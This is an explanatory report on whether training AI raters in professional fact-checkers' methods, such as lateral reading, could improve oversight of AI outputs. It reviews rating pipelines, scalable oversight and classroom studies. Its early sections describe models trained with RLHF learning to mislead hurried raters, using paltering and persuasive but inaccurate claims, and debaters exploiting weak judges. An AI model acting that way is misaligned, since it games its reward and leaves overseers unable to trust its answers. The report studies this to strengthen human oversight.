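# Training human overseers to verify AI outputs with fact-checkers' methods

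## Human raters, AI oversight and what fact-checkers might offer

Raters are people paid to judge AI outputs, and developers use their judgments to train or evaluate models. "Overseer" is a broader term for anyone, including a rater, whose judgment decides whether an AI output or a whole system passes.

One proposal for improving this work is to teach overseers the methods of professional fact-checkers. Fact-checkers judge unfamiliar websites faster and more accurately than historians and elite students, and educators have taught parts of their method in controlled trials. The same training might help people judge AI outputs, especially those that are persuasive but wrong.

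### What raters do, and where their judgments go

OpenAI has thousands of contractors helping to improve its models, several of whom lost the work for using AI to do it (Cox, 2026, *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*). *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes one of these jobs from leaked documents. The contractor reads a real ChatGPT user's prompt, summarises what the user seems to want, and then rates and critiques a set of replies. Accuracy is one of several qualities in the rating. Under the instruction guide, an excellent reply gives "helpful and accurate assistance" and is also clear, natural and suitably warm. Anthropic confirmed to the same outlet that it also uses human review.

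Some rating tasks are about accuracy alone. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) showed people single sentences from the replies of Google's Gemini model and asked them to research each one online and mark it accurate, inaccurate, unsupported, disputed or not in need of a source. The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, a platform for online studies, and screened them for general competence but not for skill at verifying facts. Participants rated about 25 sentences an hour, or a little under two and a half minutes each. Any method borrowed from fact-checkers would need to fit into roughly that time.

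Raters' judgments become training material through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, calls the dominant method of fitting language models to human preferences. In its simplest form it has four steps:

1. Raters rank different outputs by some criterion, such as helpfulness.
2. Where several people ranked the same output, the developers combine their rankings, for instance by majority.
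3. The developers use the rankings to build a reward model, a second system that can give a score to any output at all.
4. They then adjust the original model so that it produces outputs with higher scores.

Because of the third step, a judgment that one person makes in a few minutes helps set the scores of a vast number of answers that nobody will read.

The ranking itself carries little information. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, raters most commonly compare two answers on a scale from "A much better" to "B much better", and developers often reduce the result to A or B before training. The rater may prefer an answer that is wrong, and sometimes both are. Lambert adds that AI systems now supply some of these preferences, and that the balance between human and AI feedback in the latest models is not public. The use of AI feedback therefore reduces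 what better human raters could achieve by an unknown amount.

The purpose of a rater's judgment also matters. Coyne distinguishes three roles for raters. They may extend the designers' own views to cases the designers have no time for, supply evidence about some fact, or hold a kind of authority as representatives of the public. Only raters who supply evidence need credentials such as expertise or first-hand knowledge, and training in verification has an obvious purpose for them. If a developer wants to know what the public finds offensive, a representative sample is more useful than a skilled one, and a course in fact-checking might even make the sample less representative.

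### When the wrong answer is the convincing one

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish between whether an answer is correct, whether a person with only a few minutes to judge it approves of it, and what score the reward model gives it. Developers want correct answers, but establishing correctness can take experts with no time limit, which costs too much at scale. So developers collect quick approvals, build a reward model that imitates them, and train on its scores. If hurried people tend to approve of assertive, flattering or long-winded answers, the reward model will score those answers highly and training will make them more common. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, RLHF raised people's approval of a model's answers while barely changing how many were correct.

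A model can mislead people without setting out to deceive them. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, pointed out that a system trained on human judgments may have no notion of truth apart from the answers people call best. They expected advanced systems to give answers that sound plausible but are "wrong in nonobvious ways", even if those systems outperform people only in a narrow field.

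Later measurements fit that expectation, with some qualifications. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF pushed the share of responses with a perfect rating above 80%, and that on one benchmark it also made four kinds of misleading language more frequent: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims, and paltering, which means misleading someone with statements that are literally true. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), researchers deliberately trained chatbots to change people's political views. Training with a reward model made the chatbots 2.3 percentage points more persuasive and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. This loss of accuracy was small and avoidable, since supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates chosen examples, raised accuracy by 4.9 points in the same models without a significant change in persuasiveness.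 The effect on accuracy depends on what trainers reward, and under RLHF they reward whatever the rater accepts.

### Discernment and mere suspicion

Making raters harder to convince is the natural remedy, but it can go wrong because overseers can make two kinds of error. They can accept a wrong output (false acceptance) or reject a right one (false rejection). Suppose two raters each judge 100 answers, of which 25 are wrong, and compare them with a third who accepts every answer.

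| Rater | Wrong answers rejected (of 25) | Right answers rejected (of 75) | Correct verdicts (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discerning | 20 | 5 | 90 |
| Merely suspicious | 20 | 60 | 35 |
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 75 |

The discerning rater and the suspicious rater each make five false acceptances, but the suspicious rater makes 60 false rejections and the discerning rater only five. The suspicious rater rejects four in five answers whether they are right or wrong, so a rejection from this rater gives no information about whether an answer is right. Discernment is the ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones, whereas general scepticism is a greater readiness to reject everything. In this example, general scepticism produces far more errors than blind trust.

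Both raters would score 80% on a test made up entirely of wrong answers. This could mislead anyone evaluating a course, because almost any lesson in being careful could just make people suspicious, and evaluators can only detect that with a test that includes correct answers.

The harm done by suspicion depends on the task. A rater choosing the better of two answers can distrust both equally and still rank them as before. When raters judge single sentences, as in Jain and colleagues' study, suspicion directly affects the data, and training a model on the suspicious rater's verdicts would steer it away from 60 correct answers.

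### Overseeing a system that knows more than its overseers

In the cases discussed so far, the rater could have found out the truth given enough time. Scalable oversight methods aim to let people supervise AI systems reliably on tasks where the system knows more or can do more than they can. (Jain and colleagues prefer "amplified oversight", because "scalable" may also suggest just reviewing more outputs.) These methods are hard to test, because we can't tell whether the oversight worked if nobody in the experiment can recognise a right answer.

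Sandwiching, which the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, gets around this. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure. Experimenters pick a task on which a model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without the experts' help, and the experts score the result only once the non-experts are satisfied with it. This expert check will not be available when systems outperform everyone. Cotra's example is medical advice. A language model has absorbed more medical research than any clinician, along with a great deal of debunked research and uninformed talk. The test is whether people with no medical training can get it to give only sound advice, without consulting a clinician or the medical literature.

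Bowman and colleagues tried a simplified version, with known answers in place of experts and ordinary chat as the only tool. Participants answered hard exam questions, or questions about a long story they had five minutes to deal with. With the model's help, they beat the model alone by about 10 percentage points and their own unaided scores by up to 36. Each task had only five participants, and the researchers excluded one from each for doing too well unaided. One of the two scored 84% on the exam questions, against 57% for the other four participants, and the other scored 89% on the story questions, against 49%. These results suggest that choosing the right person for oversight may matter a great deal, though two people are little evidence.

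Researchers still use this design. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies it to users who lack the expertise to check the software a model builds for them, and measures success by how close their supervision comes to an expert's.

Sandwiching seems well suited to testing trained overseers: researchers could teach half of the non-experts to work like fact-checkers and have the experts score both halves. However, its strict rules forbid non-experts from using anything the experts have already written, and fact-checkers work largely by looking up what other people have written. A test of their method would have to relax that rule, and would then measure oversight only where the answer, or good evidence for it, is already published. That is true of many questions people ask chatbots today, but not of the questions for which researchers invented scalable oversight.

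### Looking for good judges

The idea of training the humans who oversee AI goes back at least to an essay that Irving and Askell wrote at OpenAI as an appeal to social scientists. Their main example was debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a human judge picks the winner. They suspected that debate would amplify a judge's strengths or weaknesses. A strong judge would follow arguments that he or she could not have invented and reach answers otherwise out of reach, while the debaters would learn to exploit a weak judge's biases. If so, debate would work only with judges above some threshold of ability. Irving and Askell called this picture "only intuition" and said that nobody knew whether people fall above or below the threshold.

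Irving and Askell drew hope from forecasting. The psychologist Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project had found amateurs who predicted world events better than their peers and many professionals, and who kept it up for years. The skill of these "superforecasters" could be traced to particular methods and habits of thought. It improved with practice and teamwork, and even brief training in probability helped ordinary forecasters for a year or two. Irving and Askell proposed looking for "superjudges" in the same way. They asked how well people judge without training, whether good judges can be identified, whether skill in one field carries over to another, which kinds of training work, and whether groups do better than individuals. They also noted that people designing oversight, unlike most social scientists, can train the judges or drop those who do badly.

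The essay posed these questions without answering them. Its list of possible training methods includes peer review, debiasing and argument mapping but not fact-checking, although one of the judges it imagines can check facts but "does not know where to look". Knowing where to look is much of a fact-checker's skill. Informal trials by the same researchers revealed a different weakness. In a debate over a computer science question, the lay judge sided with the liar after misunderstanding the question, a mistake that looking up sources would not correct. In a later talk about debate, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman raised the more general worry that human judging may have blind spots that training cannot remove.

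### Two jobs called fact-checking

*Fact-Checking as Idea and Practice in Journalism* (Graves and Amazeen, 2019) distinguishes two professions that share the name "fact-checker". Internal fact-checkers confirm the details of a publication's own text before it appears. *Time* and *The New Yorker* set up the first departments in the 1920s, and by the 1980s the big American newsweeklies had roughly one checker for every three or four correspondents, before cuts reduced the number of checkers. External fact-checkers assess claims that are already public, mostly by politicians. FactCheck.org began in 2003 and PolitiFact in 2007, and by early 2018 there were 149 such operations in 53 countries.

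Like an internal checker, a rater has a whole text to approve or send back, often before anyone relies on it, but like an external checker, the rater cannot assume that whoever produced it was competent or acting in good faith. The external checkers' published procedures would suit a rater well enough. They pick out discrete factual statements and leave opinions aside, rely on recognised independent authorities, and show the evidence. But their verdicts are not a definitive standard. Scholars who compared different outlets' rulings on the same claims disagree about how consistent they are, and some critics accuse fact-checkers of treating interpretation as fact, a mistake raters could also make because chatbot answers freely mix the two.

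Education researchers became interested in fact-checkers because of how quickly they evaluate unfamiliar sources, which is a narrower skill than either fact-checking or rating AI outputs requires.

### The argument in five steps

The case for training overseers this way depends on a series of claims, all of which must hold. Most of the evidence on the first three comes from students judging websites. Far fewer studies deal with people judging AI answers, and very few with trained raters.

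1. **Fact-checkers' advantage comes from a method.** It might come instead from years of practice, wide general knowledge or the sort of person who takes up the work, and a short course could pass on none of these.

2. **Ordinary people can learn the method cheaply.** Irving and Askell thought that aligning a very capable system might take thousands to tens of thousands of people and millions of short judgments. A skill that needs months of individual coaching is of little use on that scale.

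3. **People who learn it reach better verdicts, not just better habits.** A trainee may dutifully open new tabs, search, and still come down on the wrong side. The verdicts also have to improve through discernment, since general scepticism can pass for progress on a badly designed test.

4. **The method carries over from websites to AI outputs.** A website has an owner whose reputation other people may have written about. A paragraph from a chatbot has no such author, and its errors can sit next to perfectly sound statements in the same even tone.

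5. **Training adds something that AI assistance or better selection of raters does not.** A developer with money to spend on oversight could give every rater an AI tool that fetches the evidence, or could hire only people like the two whom Bowman and colleagues had to leave out. Training has to earn its place beside both.

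## What fact-checkers do that historians and students do not

The idea that fact-checkers have their own method comes mainly from one study. In *Lateral Reading* (2017), Wineburg and McGrew compared ten professional fact-checkers with ten historians and 25 Stanford undergraduates as they judged live websites and searched for information. A shorter version appeared in an academic journal as *Lateral Reading and the Nature of Expertise* (2019).

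The researchers expected all three groups to do well. Historians decide how far to trust a document by asking who wrote it and in what circumstances, and fact-checkers do something similar, mostly on a screen. The students were in their first year at a university that had rejected 95% of applicants, and all reported spending at least four hours a day online. Wineburg called the participants "the opposite of a random sample" in Stanford News' *Stanford scholars observe 'experts'*.

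Each participant had about 45 minutes for six tasks and thought aloud while the researchers recorded the screen. Before every task, the researchers reminded participants that they could leave any page, open new tabs and search as they normally would. Time limits were short because people rarely spend more than a few minutes checking anything online. Wineburg and McGrew reported three tasks in detail and described the other results as broadly consistent with them. In these three tasks, participants compared the websites of two pediatricians' organisations, judged a website about the minimum wage, and tried to find out who had paid for a lawsuit.

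| Average result | Fact-checkers | Historians | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small splinter group of pediatricians, score out of 2 | 2 | 0.7 | 0.16 |
| Main pediatricians' organisation, score out of 2 | 2 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Minimum wage site, score out of 4 before any hint | 3.3 | 1.3 | 0.52 |
| People who found the firm behind that site | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 25 |
| Time they took to find it | 3 min 25 s | 6 min | 6 min 59 s |
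| Lawsuit, score out of 4 | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| Time to name the person who paid | 2 min 8 s | 2 min 1 s | 1 min 42 s |

### Two organisations with similar names

The American Academy of Pediatrics has 64,000 members and publishes the field's leading journal. The American College of Pediatricians, which has a few hundred members, broke away from it in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples and publishes anti-gay position statements. Both had an article about bullying on their websites. In the College's article, a doctor advised schools not to build anti-bullying programmes around any particular group of pupils.

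Participants had up to five minutes to judge each site as a source on bullying. They earned two points for a specific, correct description, one for a vague answer and none for a wrong one, such as treating the two organisations as equally trustworthy. All ten fact-checkers earned full marks on both sites. Five of the historians would not say clearly which was more reliable, and 15 of the 25 students chose the College.

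Checker C, one of the fact-checkers, completed his check in less than two minutes. He spent eight seconds on the College's page before typing the organisation's name into Google. He opened its Wikipedia entry and learned that it was a socially conservative group, founded in protest at the Academy's support for adoption by gay couples. The entry linked to a newspaper story and to reports by civil rights organisations. After a minute and 20 seconds he returned to the article and noticed a phrase about not singling out any group, which he now read as a coded reference to gay pupils and pupils of colour. He said he would never have known this from the article alone.

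Wineburg and McGrew call this taking bearings, which means finding out what kind of source one has before reading it closely. Checker C did read part of the article, but only after he knew whose it was. Seven of the historians never took bearings on this task, and another did so only after spending four minutes on the article.

### Why able readers trusted the page

The historians and students who stayed on the College's site found reasons to trust it. The site had an official-looking logo, an address ending in .org and no advertisements. The article had an abstract and a list of references, and a doctor had signed it. Seven of the ten historians commented on the references, mostly as a mark of quality. Six of the ten references were articles in refereed journals, but two were Yahoo News blogs, one was an online dictionary, and one came from the Alliance Defense Fund, a conservative Christian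 legal group. One historian, who never left the page, compared the site to the medical website WebMD, judged the article "pretty reliable" and said she agreed with it. Many students cared more about layout, and one took the .org address to mean that a government agency might have subsidised the site.

Wineburg and McGrew attribute these mistakes to the representativeness heuristic, a mental shortcut that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in the 1970s. People judge whether something belongs to a category by how much it resembles a typical member. The College's page looked like the work of a medical authority, so readers assumed it was.

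Logos, .org addresses and references are weak evidence that a source is reliable. Any organisation can commission a logo or register a .org address, whatever its aims, and a writer can cite a respected journal even if the research doesn't support the argument. Readers can learn little from references unless they open them and compare them with the text. Scholarly training may have made the historians more vulnerable to being misled, since it taught them to notice and value references.

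### Checker A and Historian K

The website minimumwage.com carried an article arguing that if the United States raised wages as Denmark had, food prices would rise and jobs would disappear. The site's "About" page listed its parent as the Employment Policies Institute, which called itself a nonprofit research organisation. Berman and Company, a Washington public relations firm that lobbied for restaurants and hotels, had created both the site and the institute. Neither minimumwage.com nor the institute's website disclosed the connection to the firm.

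Participants scored nothing if they judged the site only by its surface features, and up to four points if they traced it to the firm. Those who had not found the institute within five minutes got a hint that somebody else was paying for the site, and up to three more minutes to find out who. The fact-checkers found the institute in 51 seconds on average, the historians in three minutes and 40 seconds, and the students in over five minutes. Six historians and four-fifths of the students needed the hint.

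Checker A looked at the article for six seconds before opening the "About" page. She opened the institute's website in a new tab, spent three seconds on its home page, and read the institute's description of itself, which she called "profoundly not helpful". About half a minute into the task, she searched Google for the institute's name. She read the extracts under the results, skipped the first four results, and chose SourceWatch, a website about public relations and lobbying. She read there that the institute was one of several front groups that a public relations firm had set up.

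The SourceWatch page quoted a *New York Times* reporter who had visited the institute and seen no sign that it had an office, and she followed the citation to a National Public Radio story. She used the browser's search function to find the institute's name in the story, rather than reading from the top, and confirmed what SourceWatch had reported. After a little over two minutes she returned to minimumwage.com, whose article she had barely read, and concluded that the site looked legitimate but was advancing an agenda.

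This is lateral reading, which means leaving a page soon after arriving to learn from other sites who is behind it and whether it can be trusted. Vertical reading means staying on the page and judging it by its content and appearance. According to *ReadProbe* (2023), which describes a tool for assisting lateral reading, researchers have not settled on one definition, and some use the term for any cross-checking between sources. The narrower definition above fits what Checker A did.

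Historian K had the same idea as Checker A, and a minute into the task she opened a new tab to look up minimumwage.com. But she typed "minimum wage.com", with a space, and didn't use quotation marks or add a word such as "funding". Google returned a page of results from the organisation she was investigating. She added "conservative?", but the results were no better. She went back to minimumwage.com, opened its "Research" page and tried to judge the quality of the research there, which was much closer to her work as a historian.

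Four in five students spent none of the first five minutes investigating who was behind the site. Leaving a page quickly, as the fact-checkers did, is useful only if the reader knows what to look for next. One student left the starting page quickly but then spent two minutes playing with an interactive map of state wage rates, longer than he had spent on the article.

### Slower, but better checked

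The fact-checkers were no longer faster than the other participants when the task was to find out who had paid for *Vergara v. California*, a lawsuit against California's rules on teachers' job security. The plaintiffs were nine school students. David Welch, a Silicon Valley entrepreneur, had paid their legal bill of more than a million dollars through Students Matter, an organisation he founded. Participants read a local television station's report that did not mention him, then had five minutes to search.

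The students were fastest, averaging one minute and 42 seconds, and the fact-checkers were slowest, at just over two minutes. But scores depended on how people had confirmed the answer. Finding Welch's name only on a questionable site earned one point, finding it in a well-established source earned three, and a second source brought the total to four. All but one of the fact-checkers scored three or four, while 15 of the 25 students scored two or less.

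One student found Welch's name in 34 seconds on a website that a teachers' union had created for its side of the dispute, and he accepted the name without comment. Checker D took 50 seconds. She spent nearly 20 of them scanning the search results and their extracts before choosing which to open, a practice Wineburg and McGrew call click restraint. She skipped the first three results, all of which had links to Students Matter. She opened Wikipedia and three news reports in separate tabs, found Welch in Wikipedia's section on the litigants, and confirmed his name by searching for it in a *Washington Post* article.

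Historian N looked for a primary source, as historians learn to do. He spent nearly three of his five minutes on the original court brief, which never mentions Welch. By the end he could report only what he had known at the start, that the plaintiffs had lawyers with "deep legal pockets".

### The method and the knowledge it needs

A course could teach taking bearings, lateral reading and click restraint in a few sentences, but Historian K's search shows why that might not be enough. Wineburg and McGrew list three kinds of knowledge that the fact-checkers also used.

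The fact-checkers knew a great deal about sources. Checker A knew that nonprofit status does not guarantee independence, and the fact-checkers could place websites across the political spectrum. They also knew that the top search result may not be the most authoritative, because publishers tailor their pages to rank highly. They often scanned a whole page of results, and sometimes a second or third. When searching, they put phrases in quotation marks, chose keywords carefully, and opened links in background tabs to keep their place.

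Most of the students were comfortable with multiple tabs, and both students and historians could easily tell the *New York Times* from the *National Enquirer*. But this knowledge did little for people who lacked the habit of using it, and they still tended to stay on the page they were on or browse without direction. Historian K had the right instinct but lacked the technique to act on it.

Anyone can learn to use quotation marks in a minute, but learning the reputations of hundreds of outlets probably takes years. A good reference work can substitute for some of that experience, and Checkers C and D both went to Wikipedia first. Such works would help less with a source that nobody has described.

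The fact-checkers' times are encouraging for rating work, though a rater could not trace the source behind every sentence. Checkers A and C each took about two minutes to judge one website, close to the time participants in Jain and colleagues' study spent on each sentence. The average fact-checker took three minutes and 25 seconds to trace minimumwage.com to the public relations firm.

### Does the advantage come from the method?

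People can evidently acquire the fact-checkers' habit without doing the job. The best evidence is two historians who behaved like fact-checkers. Historian H left the College's page after 20 seconds, followed a link to an evangelical organisation he recognised, and correctly guessed the group's views on homosexuality. Historian S searched for the College's name and decided from a headline that the site was "heavily ideological". On minimumwage.com, these two left the starting page after an average of 26 seconds, compared with two minutes and five seconds for the other eight historians.

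The ten historians averaged 0.7 on the College's site, with a standard deviation of 0.95. These published figures are possible only if three historians earned full marks, one earned a single point and six earned nothing. Three historians took bearings at some stage of that task. They may well be the three who earned full marks, although Wineburg and McGrew do not match scores to individuals.

General scepticism cannot explain the fact-checkers' success on this task, since they recognised the Academy as reliable as readily as they recognised the College as unreliable. A participant who distrusted both equally would have scored badly, although Wineburg told Stanford News that scepticism may be more useful online than knowledge or traditional research skills. The minimum wage task had no honest website for comparison, so it could not have shown whether a participant was merely suspicious.

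Other explanations remain possible. The fact-checkers did this kind of work every day, and Wineburg and McGrew point out that they could lose their jobs over an error. Eight of the ten worked in New York or Washington, where they may well have encountered industry front groups. Even Historian H relied on recognising an organisation. A comparison of existing professionals cannot separate the effect of the method from the effects of this experience or of the kind of person who becomes a fact-checker. Several research groups have run a more direct test by teaching the method to people outside the profession.

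The numbers are also small. With ten people in a group, two or three unusual participants can move an average a long way, and the researchers acknowledge that a larger sample might have produced different results. On the lawsuit they report a significant difference between fact-checkers and students but none between fact-checkers and historians. (The overall test statistic printed for that task is identical to the one for the College's site, apparently by mistake.)

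Wineburg and McGrew also chose the websites and wrote the scoring rules, and McGrew was one of the two people who tested whether coders could apply those rules consistently. The coders agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.90, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. This shows that the rules were clear, but not that they rewarded the right thing. The student who found Welch on the union's website had the correct answer, but he would have earned one point out of four under the rules. Rewarding confirmation is reasonable, because the next partisan website might be wrong, but it means the scores measure good practice as well as accuracy.

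For the oversight of AI, the larger limitation is the kind of checking the tasks required. On the bullying and minimum wage sites, participants had to do a source check (judging a text by who produced it and what others say of them) but not a claim check (judging one statement by evidence independent of the text that makes it). Checker A learned that the restaurant industry's lobbyists were behind an article about wages, which was a good reason for caution but did not tell her whether higher wages raise food prices or cost jobs. A rater deciding whether to mark a claim about those effects accurate would still have had most of the checking to do. The lawsuit task was closer to a claim check, and there the fact-checkers' advantage over the historians was smaller and less certain.

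No one seems to have repeated the comparison with a new group of fact-checkers. In a related study, McGrew's *Internet or Archive?*, the same three kinds of participant researched a contentious historical claim. Historians as well as fact-checkers found efficient routes to reliable information, which suggests that knowing the subject can make up for some of what historians lacked in the original comparison. Earlier research that Wineburg and McGrew review is consistent with this. Car enthusiasts were better than other people at spotting errors in Wikipedia articles about engines, and psychology lecturers spent longer than their students scanning search results on psychological topics. The lecturers' behaviour looks a lot like click restraint, although they had no training as fact-checkers.

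### The rest of the job

Spending five minutes on an unfamiliar website is only a small part of what fact-checkers do. *Show Me the Work* (2025) divides the work of independent fact-checking organisations into choosing a claim, searching for evidence, reaching a verdict and writing it up. It notes that researchers still do not know exactly how fact-checkers reason when reaching a verdict. Wineburg and McGrew's recordings show the search in detail but show less about how fact-checkers weigh conflicting evidence.

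Much of the work is slow. Fact-checkers interviewed for *Some Observations on Fact-Checking Work with Implications for Computational Support* (2023) described reading published reports and, for technical claims, talking to experts, preferably more than one. They remember who was useful on earlier stories and watch for supposed experts who disguise their real position. *Human and technological infrastructures of fact-checking* (2022) reports that in-house checkers verify every line of a story, relying heavily on Google but preferring reputable primary sources. Many fact-checkers therefore share Historian N's instinct, but he chose a document that did not contain the answer and stayed with it too long.

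Fact-checkers also work in teams. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) reports that at RMIT ABC Fact Check in Australia, three experts check a statement and the whole team decides on the verdict. A rater usually has a few minutes and nobody to consult.

### How often fact-checkers agree with one another

If fact-checkers' methods lead to the truth, different fact-checkers should usually reach the same verdict. Agreement does not prove them right, since they could share a mistake, but frequent disagreement would mean that some of them are wrong or that the question has no clear answer.

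Fact-checkers' published verdicts generally agree. The American Press Institute's *Fact-checker agreement during U.S. presidential campaigns* covers 150 claims from advertisements in the 2008 and 2012 elections. Every combination of the main American fact-checkers reached similar conclusions on at least 95% of them. In *"Fact-checking" fact checkers*, Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023) found 749 claims that both Snopes and PolitiFact had checked, of which 69.6% received identical ratings. They reviewed the other 228 by hand and attributed nearly all the differences to rating scales, timing, emphasis or slightly different wording, counting only one real contradiction.

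That count is generous. In one of the pairs, Snopes rated as false a claim that members of Congress had given themselves a 21% pay rise, while PolitiFact rated it mostly false because their office budgets had gone up. The two outlets agreed on the facts but chose different labels. The difference hardly matters to a reader, but it would show up as a disagreement in a developer's ratings data.

In *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers*, Markowitz, Levine and colleagues (2023) reached a similar conclusion about Donald Trump's statements as president. The *Washington Post* and PolitiFact almost always agreed on whether a statement was false, but their ratings of how false it was had a correlation of only 0.45. The *Post*'s database contained only statements it had judged false or misleading, so a statement that PolitiFact called half true and the *Post* found nothing wrong with would be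 missing. More than a fifth of the PolitiFact statements in the comparison were missing, and the two fact-checkers may have disagreed about some of them.

Agreement is also easier to reach when most of the verdicts are the same. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) analyses 214,646 published fact-checks, of which 76.3% were rated false, 19.4% unclear and 4.3% true. Two outlets assigning verdicts at random in those proportions would still agree on about 62% of claims (0.763² + 0.194² + 0.043² ≈ 0.62). Fact-checkers also choose what to check, so they can avoid claims that nobody could settle. Even published verdicts are less consistent when the claims come from live debate. Lelo compared five Brazilian groups' verdicts on the 2022 presidential debates and found widespread inconsistency, which he attributed to conflicting methods and different interpretations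 of the candidates' words.

Researchers can measure agreement among fact-checkers more clearly by having several of them rate the same material. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021), three fact-checkers researched 207 articles that Facebook's systems had flagged for checking. All three chose the same category, such as true, misleading or false, for 49.3% of the articles. Two of the three agreed on another 42%, and all three differed on the remaining 8.7%, so any two of them agreed on about 63% of articles on average. Their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.38. On a finer scale of accuracy, their ratings had an average correlation of 0.69 for nonpolitical articles and 0.56 for political ones.

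For *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (2023), Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues hired panels of six fact-checkers from leading national media organisations to judge popular news articles within a day or two of publication. Usually five of them rated each article. Agreement between them was 0.42 (kappa), which the researchers describe as quite low. The fact-checkers often had no published verdict to consult, much like a rater faced with a new claim.

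Experts judging AI answers face a similar difficulty. For *NewsBench* (2026), specialists checked claims in AI answers about the news, and their agreement was 0.39 on a scale much like kappa. They mostly agreed about the facts but differed over how strictly to apply the standard. For example, experts could reasonably disagree about whether the evidence supported "most" in the claim that "most states" openly criticise the legitimacy of the UN Security Council's structure. But some of the experts' verdicts may have been plain mistakes. A fact-checker reviewed more than 200 claims that the experts had accepted and an AI judge had marked false. In 60% of these cases, the AI judge was right or the claim was ambiguous. One such claim was that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained.

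Better searching would have caught the mistake about Iran, but raters can't use it to decide how much evidence "most states" requires. They need clearer instructions or several independent opinions for that. Because professionals also disagree, a trained rater can't be expected to match them every time. On articles as difficult as those from Facebook, a rater who matched one fact-checker's verdict two times out of three would be doing about as well as another fact-checker.

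## Teaching the method to ordinary people

The Stanford History Education Group, which Wineburg founded, turned the fact-checkers' habits into a free curriculum called Civic Online Reasoning. Other educators wrote similar courses, and several thousand people have taken one of these courses in studies that tested them before and after. Most were school pupils or college students judging websites and social media posts.

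### What a lesson contains

*Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* (Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues, 2022) includes a complete plan for one of the high school lessons. The teacher displays the website of the Against Malaria Foundation and judges it aloud by its appearance, noting that the address ends in .com, the design is plain, the text is mostly short bullet points, and red tabs ask for donations. The teacher then asks what the class has learned about the organisation behind the site, and the answer should be nothing. Working in groups, pupils look the organisation up elsewhere and find that it is a respected British charity, which the charity evaluator GiveWell rates as highly cost-effective.

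The next example is a Twitter post by Joseph Mercola, a doctor with more than 280,000 followers. It looks well supported because it states a specific fact and links to an article. When pupils look Mercola up, they find that he sells dietary supplements and that the US Food and Drug Administration warned him and his company three times about illegal medical claims. A pupil who simply became more suspicious would misjudge the charity, which, unlike Mercola, is more reliable than it looks.

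Pupils get feedback in a class discussion and answer a worksheet question about how they know that the sources they consulted are themselves trustworthy. Pupils in one class in Lincoln, Nebraska, had little trouble telling the charity from the doctor, according to Lincoln Public Schools' *Stanford study is latest LPS effort to teach digital citizenship*.

In this part of the lesson, the teacher acts out the method that pupils should avoid. To teach the right method, an expert thinks aloud while searching so that beginners can follow the reasoning. Breakstone, Smith and colleagues (2021), in another paper called *Lateral reading*, did this with screen recordings for an online course. Students first judged a source themselves using guiding questions, then watched one of the researchers check the same source so they could see what they had missed. One example was an article from the American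 Council on Science and Health, which describes itself as a pro-science consumer group but takes money from companies with a stake in the policies it tries to influence, such as taxes on sugary drinks.

Many courses condense the method into a routine called SIFT, which the educator Mike Caulfield devised. *Can You Tell Me?* (2026) lists its four steps:

1. Stop before reading further.
2. Investigate the source by finding out who produced it and what others say about them.
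3. Find better coverage of the same claim.
4. Trace the claim back to its original context.

Investigating the source is a source check, but finding better coverage is closer to a claim check, because the reader can leave the first page and look for a more reliable source that reports the same thing.

Caulfield was also one of the researchers on a trial of an earlier version of the routine, described in *Improving college students’ fact-checking strategies through lateral reading instruction* (Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues, 2021). Students learned techniques such as adding "Wikipedia" to the name of an organisation in a search, or searching with a picture to find where it first appeared. They also learned to "circle back", or start again, when a search went nowhere. Historian K needed that advice when Google kept returning the organisation she was investigating.

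Teaching more techniques does not necessarily make a better course. Before their main trial, Wineburg and colleagues tried out six lessons with 441 pupils at a school on the West Coast of the United States. Scores rose, but the pupils' answers and the teachers' comments persuaded the researchers to teach fewer strategies and spend more time on lateral reading. The curriculum has since grown again, and Digital Inquiry Group's *new curriculum materials for the civics classroom* include a lesson on claims by AI chatbots. (The Digital Inquiry Group is the new name of Wineburg's old research group.)

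### How researchers measure the skill

Many studies of misinformation show people a headline, a screenshot or an invented post and ask how credible it is. *Measuring what matters*, which examines tests of lateral reading, explains that such material can fail to test that skill. Participants cannot look up the author of an invented post, so they can judge only its wording, which is vertical reading.

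One test of this kind used a fictional tweet about left-wing extremists damaging the world economy, which participants were supposed to reject as polarising. But *Foreign Policy*, a well-regarded magazine, has published an article with a similar headline about far-right extremism. Someone who had learned to distrust such headlines would do well on the test but wrongly reject the magazine. A lateral reader would look the magazine up and find it credible.

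Asking people about their habits does not work either. Before the lessons, the college students in Brodsky and colleagues' trial said they checked sources this way between "sometimes" and "often" when doing schoolwork. On the test, only 7% did so and reached the right conclusion on at least one of four problems.

Researchers therefore prefer to give people a live website, let them search freely and ask them to explain their judgment. A common task uses the website of Friends of Science, an organisation that argues humans are not responsible for climate change. The site has a .org address, cites scientific studies and lists staff with advanced degrees. People who search elsewhere can quickly find that the fossil fuel industry funds the organisation.

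Brodsky and colleagues scored each explanation from 0 to 4:

| Score | What the student did |
|---|---|
| 0 | Made no effort |
| 1 | Reacted to the original content or described it |
| 2 | Showed an intention to investigate but did not search elsewhere |
| 3 | Read laterally but reached the wrong conclusion or researched something irrelevant |
| 4 | Read laterally and judged the content correctly |

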